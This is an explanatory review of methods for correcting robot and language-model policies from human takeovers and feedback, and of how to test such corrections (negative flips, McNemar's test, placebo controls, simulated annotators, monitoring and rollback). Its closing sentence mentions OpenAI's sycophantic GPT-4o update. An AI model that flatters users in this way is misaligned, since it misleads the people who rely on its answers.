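When a robot is about to knock a mug into a coffee machine, a person can take the controls, steer the robot clear and hand control back. A recording of the takeover shows what the robot did beforehand and what the person did instead. Developers can use it to retrain the robot's model on the person's movements or to build a separate correction that leaves the model unchanged. Because both approaches can use the same recording, robots allow an unusually direct comparison between them.

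The model that controls a robot is called a policy. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements called action chunks.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The simplest way to train a policy is to record an expert doing the task and treat each movement as a label. But one mistake can put a robot trained this way in a situation the expert never encountered, where it is likely to make another (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the expert's path at each step and never returns, it will spend about 11 of 50 steps off the path on average, compared with 0.5 if it recovered at once. In general, a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visited can make up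 to about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels for the situations the robot itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each one.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

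If the final policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost compared with the expert over a task of $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When mistakes are easy to recover from, this bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

Step 3 is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that an expert who gives labels while the robot keeps moving gets no feedback from their own actions. If control switches back and forth, the controls seem to lag, and the expert may overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the person takes over when the robot enters a dangerous situation and keeps full control until they hand it back:

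$$a_t = g_t\,a_t^{\text{human}} + (1-g_t)\,a_t^{\text{robot}}$$

The gate $g_t$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and only the steps with $g_t = 1$ go into the training data. The formula resembles the one for language patches, but here a person decides when the correction applies.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The policy trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the one trained with plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers say these counts are too small to be statistically reliable.

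They also trained several networks and recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They used the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times as high when the car started in situations above this threshold as in situations below it.

Developers still use this approach. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a model for desktop tasks, keeps only the human-controlled steps from successful attempts. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a model for handling soft objects, treats a falling rate of takeovers as a sign that the policy may need no more of them. But each takeover occupies a robot and an operator, which *HIL-UMI* (2026) identifies as a limit on such methods. It therefore matters how much a policy can learn from a few takeovers.

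### How OopsieRecover works

The movements recorded in a human takeover may no longer be right if someone later moves an object, such as a mug, but the reason for the takeover still applies. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) try to extract that reason and use it to guide a frozen policy.

The person who takes over also describes the correction in a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", and assigns it a type so that the program can group similar corrections. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then picks out the objects and parts involved. The program tracks these as sets of points in space, and the vision-language model writes a cost function for them:

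$$C = G\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate $G$ is 1 when the correction is relevant, for instance when the mug is near the machine, and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ measures how badly the robot violates the correction, $C_{\text{task}}$ discourages actions that keep it from making progress, and $\lambda$ balances the two.

Next, the program calibrates the correction using the steps just before the takeover. It calculates the score $G \times C_{\text{correction}}$ at each step and sets a threshold at the lowest score among the steps where the gate was on. For example, if $C_{\text{correction}}$ is the number of centimetres by which the mug has entered a safety margin, and the scores were 1, 3 and 5, the threshold is 1.

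The cost must then pass two checks. First, the average score before the takeover must be higher than the average during it and, if the robot carried on with the task afterwards, higher than the average after it. If the scores during the takeover were 2, 0 and 0, the average fell from 3 to 0.7, which is the required direction. Second, the score must have exceeded the threshold at least once before the takeover. This check is easy to pass because the threshold is the lowest score from before the takeover, so it fails only if the gate stayed off or the score never varied. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the cost. After a fixed number of attempts, the program keeps the latest version even if it still fails.

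In a new scene, the vision-language model finds the same kinds of object again. When the score exceeds the threshold, the frozen policy proposes several action chunks, and the program predicts how each would move the points. The robot carries out the chunk $k$ with the lowest total cost over its $H$ steps:

$$J^{(k)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,h-1}\, C\big(\hat{P}^{(k)}_h\big)$$

where $\hat{P}^{(k)}_h$ is the predicted position of the points at step $h$ and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives earlier steps more weight.

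### Results against fine-tuning

Bahety and colleagues compared OopsieRecover with a version of HG-DAgger that fine-tunes the policy with LoRA on the same takeovers. They used three simulated kitchen tasks, with 5 to 8 corrections per task and 50 test episodes per method. They tested the methods in the scene where the person had given the correction, in the same scene with the objects moved, and in a new scene. Fine-tuning raised success by 40 per cent in the original scene but failed to generalise to the other two conditions, where OopsieRecover did significantly better than every other method.

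With 3 to 6 corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed 61.0 per cent of the stages of three real-robot tasks, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. Its lead was statistically significant in the original and new scenes, but when only the objects had moved, it was not clearly better than the uncorrected policy.

The largest gap was on the task of placing a mug in a coffee machine. OopsieRecover succeeded in 84 per cent of tests after 8 corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28 per cent. The paper gives conflicting counts of HG-DAgger's corrections, "the same number" in the text and "three times as many" in a figure caption. HG-DAgger received its corrections in batches of ten, so it cannot have had exactly 8 or 24.

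The researchers tested the gate with a correction learned from a single takeover. In ten new scenes, they steered the robot towards the machine's steam handle, and each time the gate fired and the robot avoided the handle. All ten scenes needed the correction, so the test does not show how often the gate would fire by mistake.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is not entirely fair, because OopsieRecover also used the person's explanation and information about everyday objects from a vision-language model. In simulation, it also used the simulator's physics to predict the outcome of each action chunk, which is impossible on a real robot. Two other baselines suggest that the vision-language model alone does not explain the gain. One used the model to choose better actions for the steps before each takeover, then fine-tuned on them, and generally did worse than HG-DAgger. The other used the model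 to write a reward from the task description, without any corrections, and also failed to generalise. It would be useful to test OopsieRecover with the explanations but no recorded takeovers.

OopsieRecover also shares the basic limit of recombination, which is that choosing among candidate chunks cannot help if none of them is good. The developer can add simple movements along each axis to the set of candidates, but these are not enough for a task like folding a towel. The costs also depend on positions, so they cannot directly express a correction such as "grip it more gently".

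### Using the same takeovers in different ways

Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *FlowDAgger* because none of their methods received an explanation. They worked with policies that turn random noise into a movement in about ten small steps, with different noise producing different movements. FlowDAgger runs the steps backwards from the person's movement to find the noise that would have produced it. It then keeps the policy frozen and trains a small network to supply such noise in similar situations.

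The researchers compared this method with LoRA and with a separate module that adds a correction to the policy's movements. The first results column gives average success on 12 simulated tasks, each with its own corrections. For the other two columns, they adapted the policy to a hammering task, then tested it on that task and on five others. Full fine-tuning used new demonstrations instead of takeovers.

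| Method | Average of 12 tasks | Hammering | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53% | 40% | 96% |
| Module that adds to the movement | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| LoRA | 68% | 68% | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning on demonstrations | 71% | 80% | 2% |
| FlowDAgger | 78% | 84% | 88% |

Fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, but the new data apparently came only from the hammering task. Mixing in examples from the other tasks might have prevented much of the forgetting. Freezing the policy, as FlowDAgger does, did not prevent all side effects. Success on one of the five other tasks still fell from 96 to 56 per cent.

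With 5 to 20 episodes containing takeovers, FlowDAgger beat full fine-tuning on six of eight real-robot tasks, tied on one, and did slightly worse on one. Like OopsieRecover, it depends on what the frozen policy can already do, because no choice of noise will produce a movement far outside the policy's range.

Retraining can also make better use of takeovers. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that displays the robot's planned path, so the operator can intervene before an error. Their method, PHIL, pairs each plan the operator rejected with the movement that replaced it, and uses a loss similar to DPO's to train the policy to prefer the replacement. With five correction episodes, PHIL averaged 70.3 per cent success on four real tasks, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger.

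In that comparison, HG-DAgger used only takeovers made without the headset. A further experiment separated the effect of the data from that of the training method. The table shows average success on the four tasks when the original policy was trained on few demonstrations.

| Five correction episodes | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|
| All without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| All with the preview | 40% | 54% |
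| Three without and two with | 52% | 12% |

With a mixture of takeovers, HG-DAgger performed almost as well as PHIL did at its best, perhaps because the policy learned both to avoid errors and to recover from them. The same mixture severely hurt PHIL's performance, and the researchers do not explain why. Each method had only 25 trials per task, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of takeovers matters as much as the training method. These differences also make OopsieRecover's lead over one version of HG-DAgger weaker evidence against retraining in general.

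### Which failures one sentence can fix

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* requires no takeover. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and a program adds the extra movement to the frozen policy's own.

An added movement can help only if the robot has the right plan. To find out how often it does, one annotator took the instructions on which two policies failed and sorted them by type of failure.

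| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a position such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picks the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but moves too much or too little | 23% | 22% |
| Abandons the task after the first step | 5% | 7% |

The method can address only the third kind, and the results fit this. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, a one-sentence correction per run of ten trials raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without a correction.

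In simulation, retrying with a correction recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The policy already completed familiar tasks 93.1 per cent of the time, so some of the 65 might have succeeded on a retry without a correction, which the researchers did not test. They also wrote the corrections themselves, so other people might do less well.

The method has no mechanism for deciding when to apply a correction, and in simulation the researchers applied corrections only after a failure. When they instead applied one to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures.

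### When to ask for a takeover

HG-DAgger relies on a person to notice trouble in time. A program could instead monitor the policy and request help. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with one expert for each of the five phases of a pushing task: approaching, lining up, pushing, withdrawing and returning. Uncertainty in how the router weights these experts can signal trouble, but it also rises when the robot moves normally from one phase to the next. If the router gives 47.5 per cent of the weight each to approaching and lining up, the robot is probably between phases. The same split between approaching and returning has identical entropy but suggests that something is wrong.

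MoE-DAgger therefore ignores a split between the current phase and the next for up to 1.5 seconds. It requests a takeover if the split lasts longer, if the uncertainty involves other phases, or if the router keeps favouring an earlier phase. The researchers replayed 100 recorded attempts and used each rule to select 30 in which to request help. With MoE-DAgger, 25 of the 30 first requests came at a useful moment in an attempt that later failed, compared with one of 30 with entropy alone.

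After about two minutes of human control per task, policies retrained on MoE-DAgger's takeovers succeeded 84 and 78 per cent of the time on two pushing tasks. The rates were 62 and 52 per cent when entropy alone triggered the takeovers, and 72 and 68 per cent when a person decided when to intervene. With only 50 trials per task, the advantage over the person could be due to chance. A simpler rule, which triggers a takeover when successive action chunks predict different next movements, did nearly as well, at 82 and 72 per cent. Unlike MoE-DAgger, it does not require anyone to label the phases of each demonstration, and the two minutes do not include the time spent labelling.

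### Which part of the policy should read the feedback

In *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rather than a person watches the robot and gives feedback such as "push right, slightly". The policy has one module that predicts how the scene will develop and another that chooses movements. To create a systematic error, the researchers added an unknown offset to every movement, either the same one in each episode or one drawn at random.

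| How the policy receives feedback | Same offset | Random offset |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 9% | 42% |
| In the prompt, without training | 0% | 16% |
| Trained, both modules read it | 2% | 42% |
| Trained, only the movement module reads it | 22% | 53% |
| The same, with markers separating feedback from the instruction | 47% | 56% |
| The same, with altered feedback added in training | 82% | 80% |

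Restricting the feedback to the movement module helped, but the examples with altered feedback helped most. These pair the same situation with different feedback and a different correct movement, so the policy has to use the feedback to get them right. Murty and colleagues' nonsense words similarly made their model use the content of its patches.

For this error, a much simpler correction worked about as well. Subtracting the agent's estimate of the offset from the original policy's movements gave 84 and 93 per cent. The final version of RoboThink, which had eight times as much training data as the versions in the table, gave 87 and 84 per cent. However, subtraction requires the developer to know the form of the error in advance.

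Zhang and colleagues also addressed errors about the goal, which an added movement cannot fix. When a user changed the task after the robot had started, the policy completed the new task only 7 per cent of the time, because it had not been trained to start from the middle of another task. When the robot first reversed its own movements and then followed the new instruction, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time without further training.

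## Testing whether a correction worked

A higher score alone is not enough reason to release a corrected model, because the gain may not extend beyond the cases the annotators saw, the model may have become worse elsewhere, and something other than the annotations may have caused the gain.

### The order of the checks

A correction cannot be tested on the examples it was based on. A fine-tuned model may have memorised them, and someone who writes a rule after reading 20 errors will word it to fit those 20.

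Testing a correction only on cases the model previously got wrong makes any change look like an improvement. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged language model twice on 25,282 questions. On the second run, 1.31 per cent of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, so about 170 of the first run's errors became right answers without any correction to the model.

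A test set also loses its value if developers keep tuning against it. *STEVE* (2026) reports that prompts optimised over many rounds on hard examples alone eventually became less accurate, and attributes this to overfitting.

The checks are best done in order of cost:

1. Test fresh examples from the slice, such as slang reviews that nobody used for the correction. If the model still gets these wrong, there is no need to continue.
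2. Test near misses, where the correction should not apply. "The chef bombed" is one, and the researchers who wrote language patches used similar control sentences.
3. Test a large random sample of ordinary inputs with both the old and new models.
4. Have people who did not write the correction design a separate audit. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of such audits.

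### Counting newly fixed and newly broken cases

Suppose a slice makes up 2 per cent of use and a correction lowers its error rate by 18 percentage points. This raises overall accuracy by 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 points. If accuracy on the other 98 per cent falls by 0.4 points, that lowers overall accuracy by 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.39 points, which is slightly more than the gain.

A correction's gain on the slice it targets is much easier to detect than its loss on ordinary cases. In 100 fresh examples from the slice, the new model might correct 24 of the old model's errors and make 6 new ones. In 2,000 ordinary cases, a loss of 0.4 points could mean 20 newly wrong answers and 12 newly right ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the newly wrong cases negative flips.

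McNemar's test compares the two counts and ignores every case where the models are both right or both wrong. With $b$ newly wrong and $c$ newly right answers, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For the ordinary cases, the statistic is 8²/32 = 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. If the correction made newly wrong and newly right answers equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 16 per cent of the time. For the slice, the statistic is 18²/30 = 10.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. A developer who looked only for statistically significant changes would see the gain on the slice, miss the loss on the ordinary cases and release a harmful correction.

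Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version, since the question is whether the model got worse. It gives 0.11 for the ordinary cases, which is still inconclusive. Their analysis also shows how many cases a test needs. If a share $f$ of answers changes and accuracy falls by $\delta$, then a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss with about

$$n = \frac{f\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2}$$

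cases. Here $f$ is 32/2,000 = 0.016 and $\delta$ is 0.004, so the developer needs about 6,200 cases. With 2,000, the chance is only 41 per cent.

Comparing the models case by case is still far more efficient than comparing their accuracy figures as if they came from separate samples. For a typical compressed language model, Kübler and colleagues estimate that treating the samples as separate would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Their method detected a loss of only 0.3 points on 20,282 questions.

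Researchers have also suggested dropping test questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which nearly halved a set of 12,032 questions. The remaining questions still included 1,662 of the 1,864 whose results changed when they compressed part of the model's working memory. Dropping questions this way is riskier when testing a correction, because the correction could break something the old model always got right, such as recognising an ordinary use of "bomb".

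### When a correction is worth its average cost

Average accuracy counts all errors equally. In the example above, the correction does more good than harm if an error in the slice is more than about 1.09 times (0.39/0.36) as harmful as an error elsewhere. A missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary second examination, so a hospital could reasonably accept the correction.

The measured loss of 0.4 points is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a gain of about 0.15 to a loss of about 0.95. If the loss were 0.95 points, slice errors would have to be about 2.6 times as harmful as ordinary ones to justify a release. The developer should estimate the relative harm before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a ratio afterwards that justifies a release. It also matters whom the new errors affect, since they may all fall on another small group.

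### Placebo controls

Researchers can test whether the content of an annotation caused an improvement by repeating the procedure with annotations that should not help. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did this with models that answer questions about images. They tested two methods, HINT and SCR, which use human annotations to train a model to rely on the relevant parts of each image. The test set had a different mix of answers from the training set, so a model could not do well by guessing from the question alone.

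| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed during training | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The models improved whether or not people had identified the right regions. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training made the models forget which answers were common in the training data. A model trained with a penalty that lowered the scores of all answers, right or wrong, reached 48.9 per cent without human annotations.

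*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests understate the value of good marks. In one training set, matching by location labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning labelled 2.6. If half the "relevant" regions are wrong, the real treatment is partly a placebo. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that the marks did not cause those particular gains, but weaker evidence that marks cannot help.

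Researchers can test whether a concept-based model depends on its concepts by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. If it does, its accuracy should fall to chance or close to it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this happened with two designs, but a third, LF-CBM, stayed almost as accurate as with the true labels, a sign of concept leakage. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly found that learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random combinations of features.

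When a correction switches features off, the control is to switch off other features that are about as active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features lowered a language model's accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine control features left accuracy at 93.6 per cent, averaged over 20 repetitions. The effect therefore came from the selected features rather than from removing any nine.

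For written feedback, the control can be a report of a failure other than the model's own. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents that tend to repeat a command after seeing it fail. Showing them a different failed command instead removed most of this effect, so the agents were mainly copying the exact command they were shown. The two commands shared most of their text, so the control probably understated how specific the effect was to the exact command.

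A placebo test also needs enough runs to detect a difference. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model revise prompts using feedback based on deliberately wrong answers. The resulting prompts did not perform significantly worse than those revised using correct answers, perhaps because the feedback mostly taught general habits such as reasoning step by step. With 30 runs per condition, each comparison had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect. Versions that also chose among candidate prompts had only five runs per condition and a 12 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence that correct answers didn't help.

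### Varying the relevance of feedback

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested whether AI agents that revise themselves make better use of relevant feedback. It first used public logs of coding agents that rewrite their own code after seeing one randomly chosen failure. Across 145 revisions, the agents repaired 8.3 per cent of the failures they had seen and 11.6 per cent of their other failures, so there was no sign that the feedback had directed the revisions.

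In a controlled experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was given a question it had got wrong and the correct answer, then rewrote its own instructions. It then answered that question correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for other questions it had got wrong. But its accuracy over all 180 questions fell by an average of 19 points, which a test on only the corrected question would have missed. Many of the newly wrong answers were in the wrong format or too long, often because the model had rewritten the line of its instructions that controlled format and length.

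The second study by He fixed that line and scored every revision on questions not used for editing or selection. For each target failure, the model received that failure, another from the same category, or one from a different category. It could rewrite everything or only one part, which He chose knowing the target. The study covered two models' written instructions and the helper code of an agent that looks up shop orders. Some versions contained planted errors. The table shows differences in percentage points.

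| | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the target: seeing it instead of a similar failure | +20.0 | +6.7 | −0.8 |
| Correct answers broken: editing one part instead of everything | −0.6 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
| Test accuracy: editing one part instead of everything, after seeing the target | +0.5 | −2.5 | +6.8 |

Relevant feedback clearly helped Qwen, but the result for Phi was not statistically significant. For the shop agent, feedback on a similar failure worked as well as feedback on the target failure, because both failures usually had the same cause. Feedback on a failure from a different category helped much less.

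Smaller edits were not reliably safer. In the shop agent, they broke more correct answers but fixed many more wrong ones. The extra fixes are hard to attribute to size alone, because He had told the editor which piece of code contained the cause. Knowing the location also mattered for Qwen. When the feedback came from a different category, a revision confined to the right section repaired 65 per cent of the test errors caused by a planted rule, compared with 8 per cent for a full rewrite.

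Neither model became more accurate on new questions when its instructions contained no planted error. The gains came mainly where many failures shared one cause that an edit could remove.

He also measured how much accuracy varied when only the spacing in the instructions changed. Across ten such variants, the net change ranged from −0.4 to +1.7 points for Qwen and from −1.7 to +4.2 for Phi. He therefore treats Qwen's 0.6-point reduction in broken answers as tentative. Developers can run the same check with few resources before attributing a small gain to a correction.

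### Simulated annotators

Many experiments replace human annotators with a program, which can make a method look better than it would be with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested a system that learned from edits to its summaries. When GPT-4o made the edits, two learning methods needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 people, one of these methods showed no significant improvement. The other did improve, but only eight participants used it, and they seemed to be simply cutting sentences.

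GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. The human results are uncertain because the researchers excluded more than half of the participants who finished the task, mostly for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged.

Simulated annotators may also notice errors that people overlook. An experiment that replaces every wrong concept with the true value assumes that annotators correct every error. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants could correct a model's concepts. The study's regression implies that a typical participant made a correction in about 12 per cent of trials where the model had a concept wrong. Excluding participants who never made a correction raises this to about 35 per cent.

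The bias can be largest where a correction is most needed. *AutoSim* (2026) examined cases where real users' search queries found nothing relevant. In those cases, a standard simulated user's query found something relevant 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a simulator trained to imitate real users.

Simulation can also err in the other direction. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States asked an AI agent for help with shopping tasks. The agent succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts at tasks it had failed all five times with a simulated user, but in only 39 per cent of attempts at tasks it had completed three times out of five. Luck in the five simulated runs may explain part of both gaps.

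A simulator is more useful if researchers first compare it with people. *TellOnce* (2026) made this comparison using 790 moments from five researchers' work with coding agents. The simulator predicted well when the researchers would correct the agent (F1 score of 0.91), but its corrections captured what they wanted only 67 per cent of the time.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people tend to take over from a robot when its progress stalls, not after a single bad movement, and that their corrections are often poor. A simulated person built on these findings ranked six learning methods in the same order as real users did. Six methods is a small test, but for choosing between methods, a simulator's ranking matters more than the exact success rates it produces.

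### Comparing methods at equal effort

A fair comparison gives each method the same amount of human time, not the same number of annotations. If reading errors and writing a rule take 30 minutes, and labelling a review takes 15 seconds, the rule should be compared with 120 labelled reviews. The total should include time spent on failed attempts, training annotators and creating any templates or group labels the method needs.

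Each method should also have the same information, base model and computing budget, including the number of settings tried. If one robot method receives the operator's explanation, its rival should too. In one test, GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, had about the same budget as a simple loop of eight rewrites. On instructions with a planted error, GEPA gained 14.4 points and the loop gained 14.5, so the more elaborate method had no visible advantage.

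Which method performs best can depend on the size of the budget. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' robot experiments, one rival method failed to learn within the fixed number of steps, and they had to run baselines for longer on one task to get meaningful results. Reporting results after 10 minutes, an hour and a day of human work would show where the ranking changes.

### Monitoring, records and rollback

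Testing should continue after release, because users may start writing differently or the correction may apply more often than expected. A developer can run the old model alongside the new one on a random sample of inputs and have people label the cases where they disagree. The developer also needs a separate sample from the slice, since a random sample would contain few of its inputs. If the correction is gated, the developer can watch for a sudden rise in how often the gate fires, which gives an early warning without any labels.

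Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A weekly test at the 5 per cent level, on new data each time, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The analysis of the coding agents by He used an e-value, a running score that avoids this problem. To monitor a correction, a developer could start the score at 1, then multiply it by 1.25 for each newly wrong answer and by 0.75 for each newly right one. If the two kinds of change are equally likely, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks. With 20 newly wrong and 12 newly right answers, the score would be about 2.7, which is below 20, so the developer would keep monitoring.

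Developers should decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback (a return to the previous version) and who can order it. Deleting a written rule or a separate correction module undoes only that correction. Restoring older weights also removes every later correction trained into the model, so developers need to keep the data and settings for each one. The original error will return after a rollback, so they also need a plan for handling it, such as sending inputs from the affected slice to a person until a better correction is ready.

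A useful record includes who supplied each annotation, what instructions they had, which model version they were correcting, who approved the change and how the change performed on each test. With this record, the developer can find and remove the affected labels if an annotator turns out to have misunderstood the task. Developers can record the test plan as He's study did, with dated versions and digital fingerprints that would reveal later edits. The study reports eight amendments that came before the relevant data and one that came after.

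Releasing corrections one at a time makes these records more informative. OpenAI combined several changes in its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so it was hard to tell which of them caused the sycophancy.
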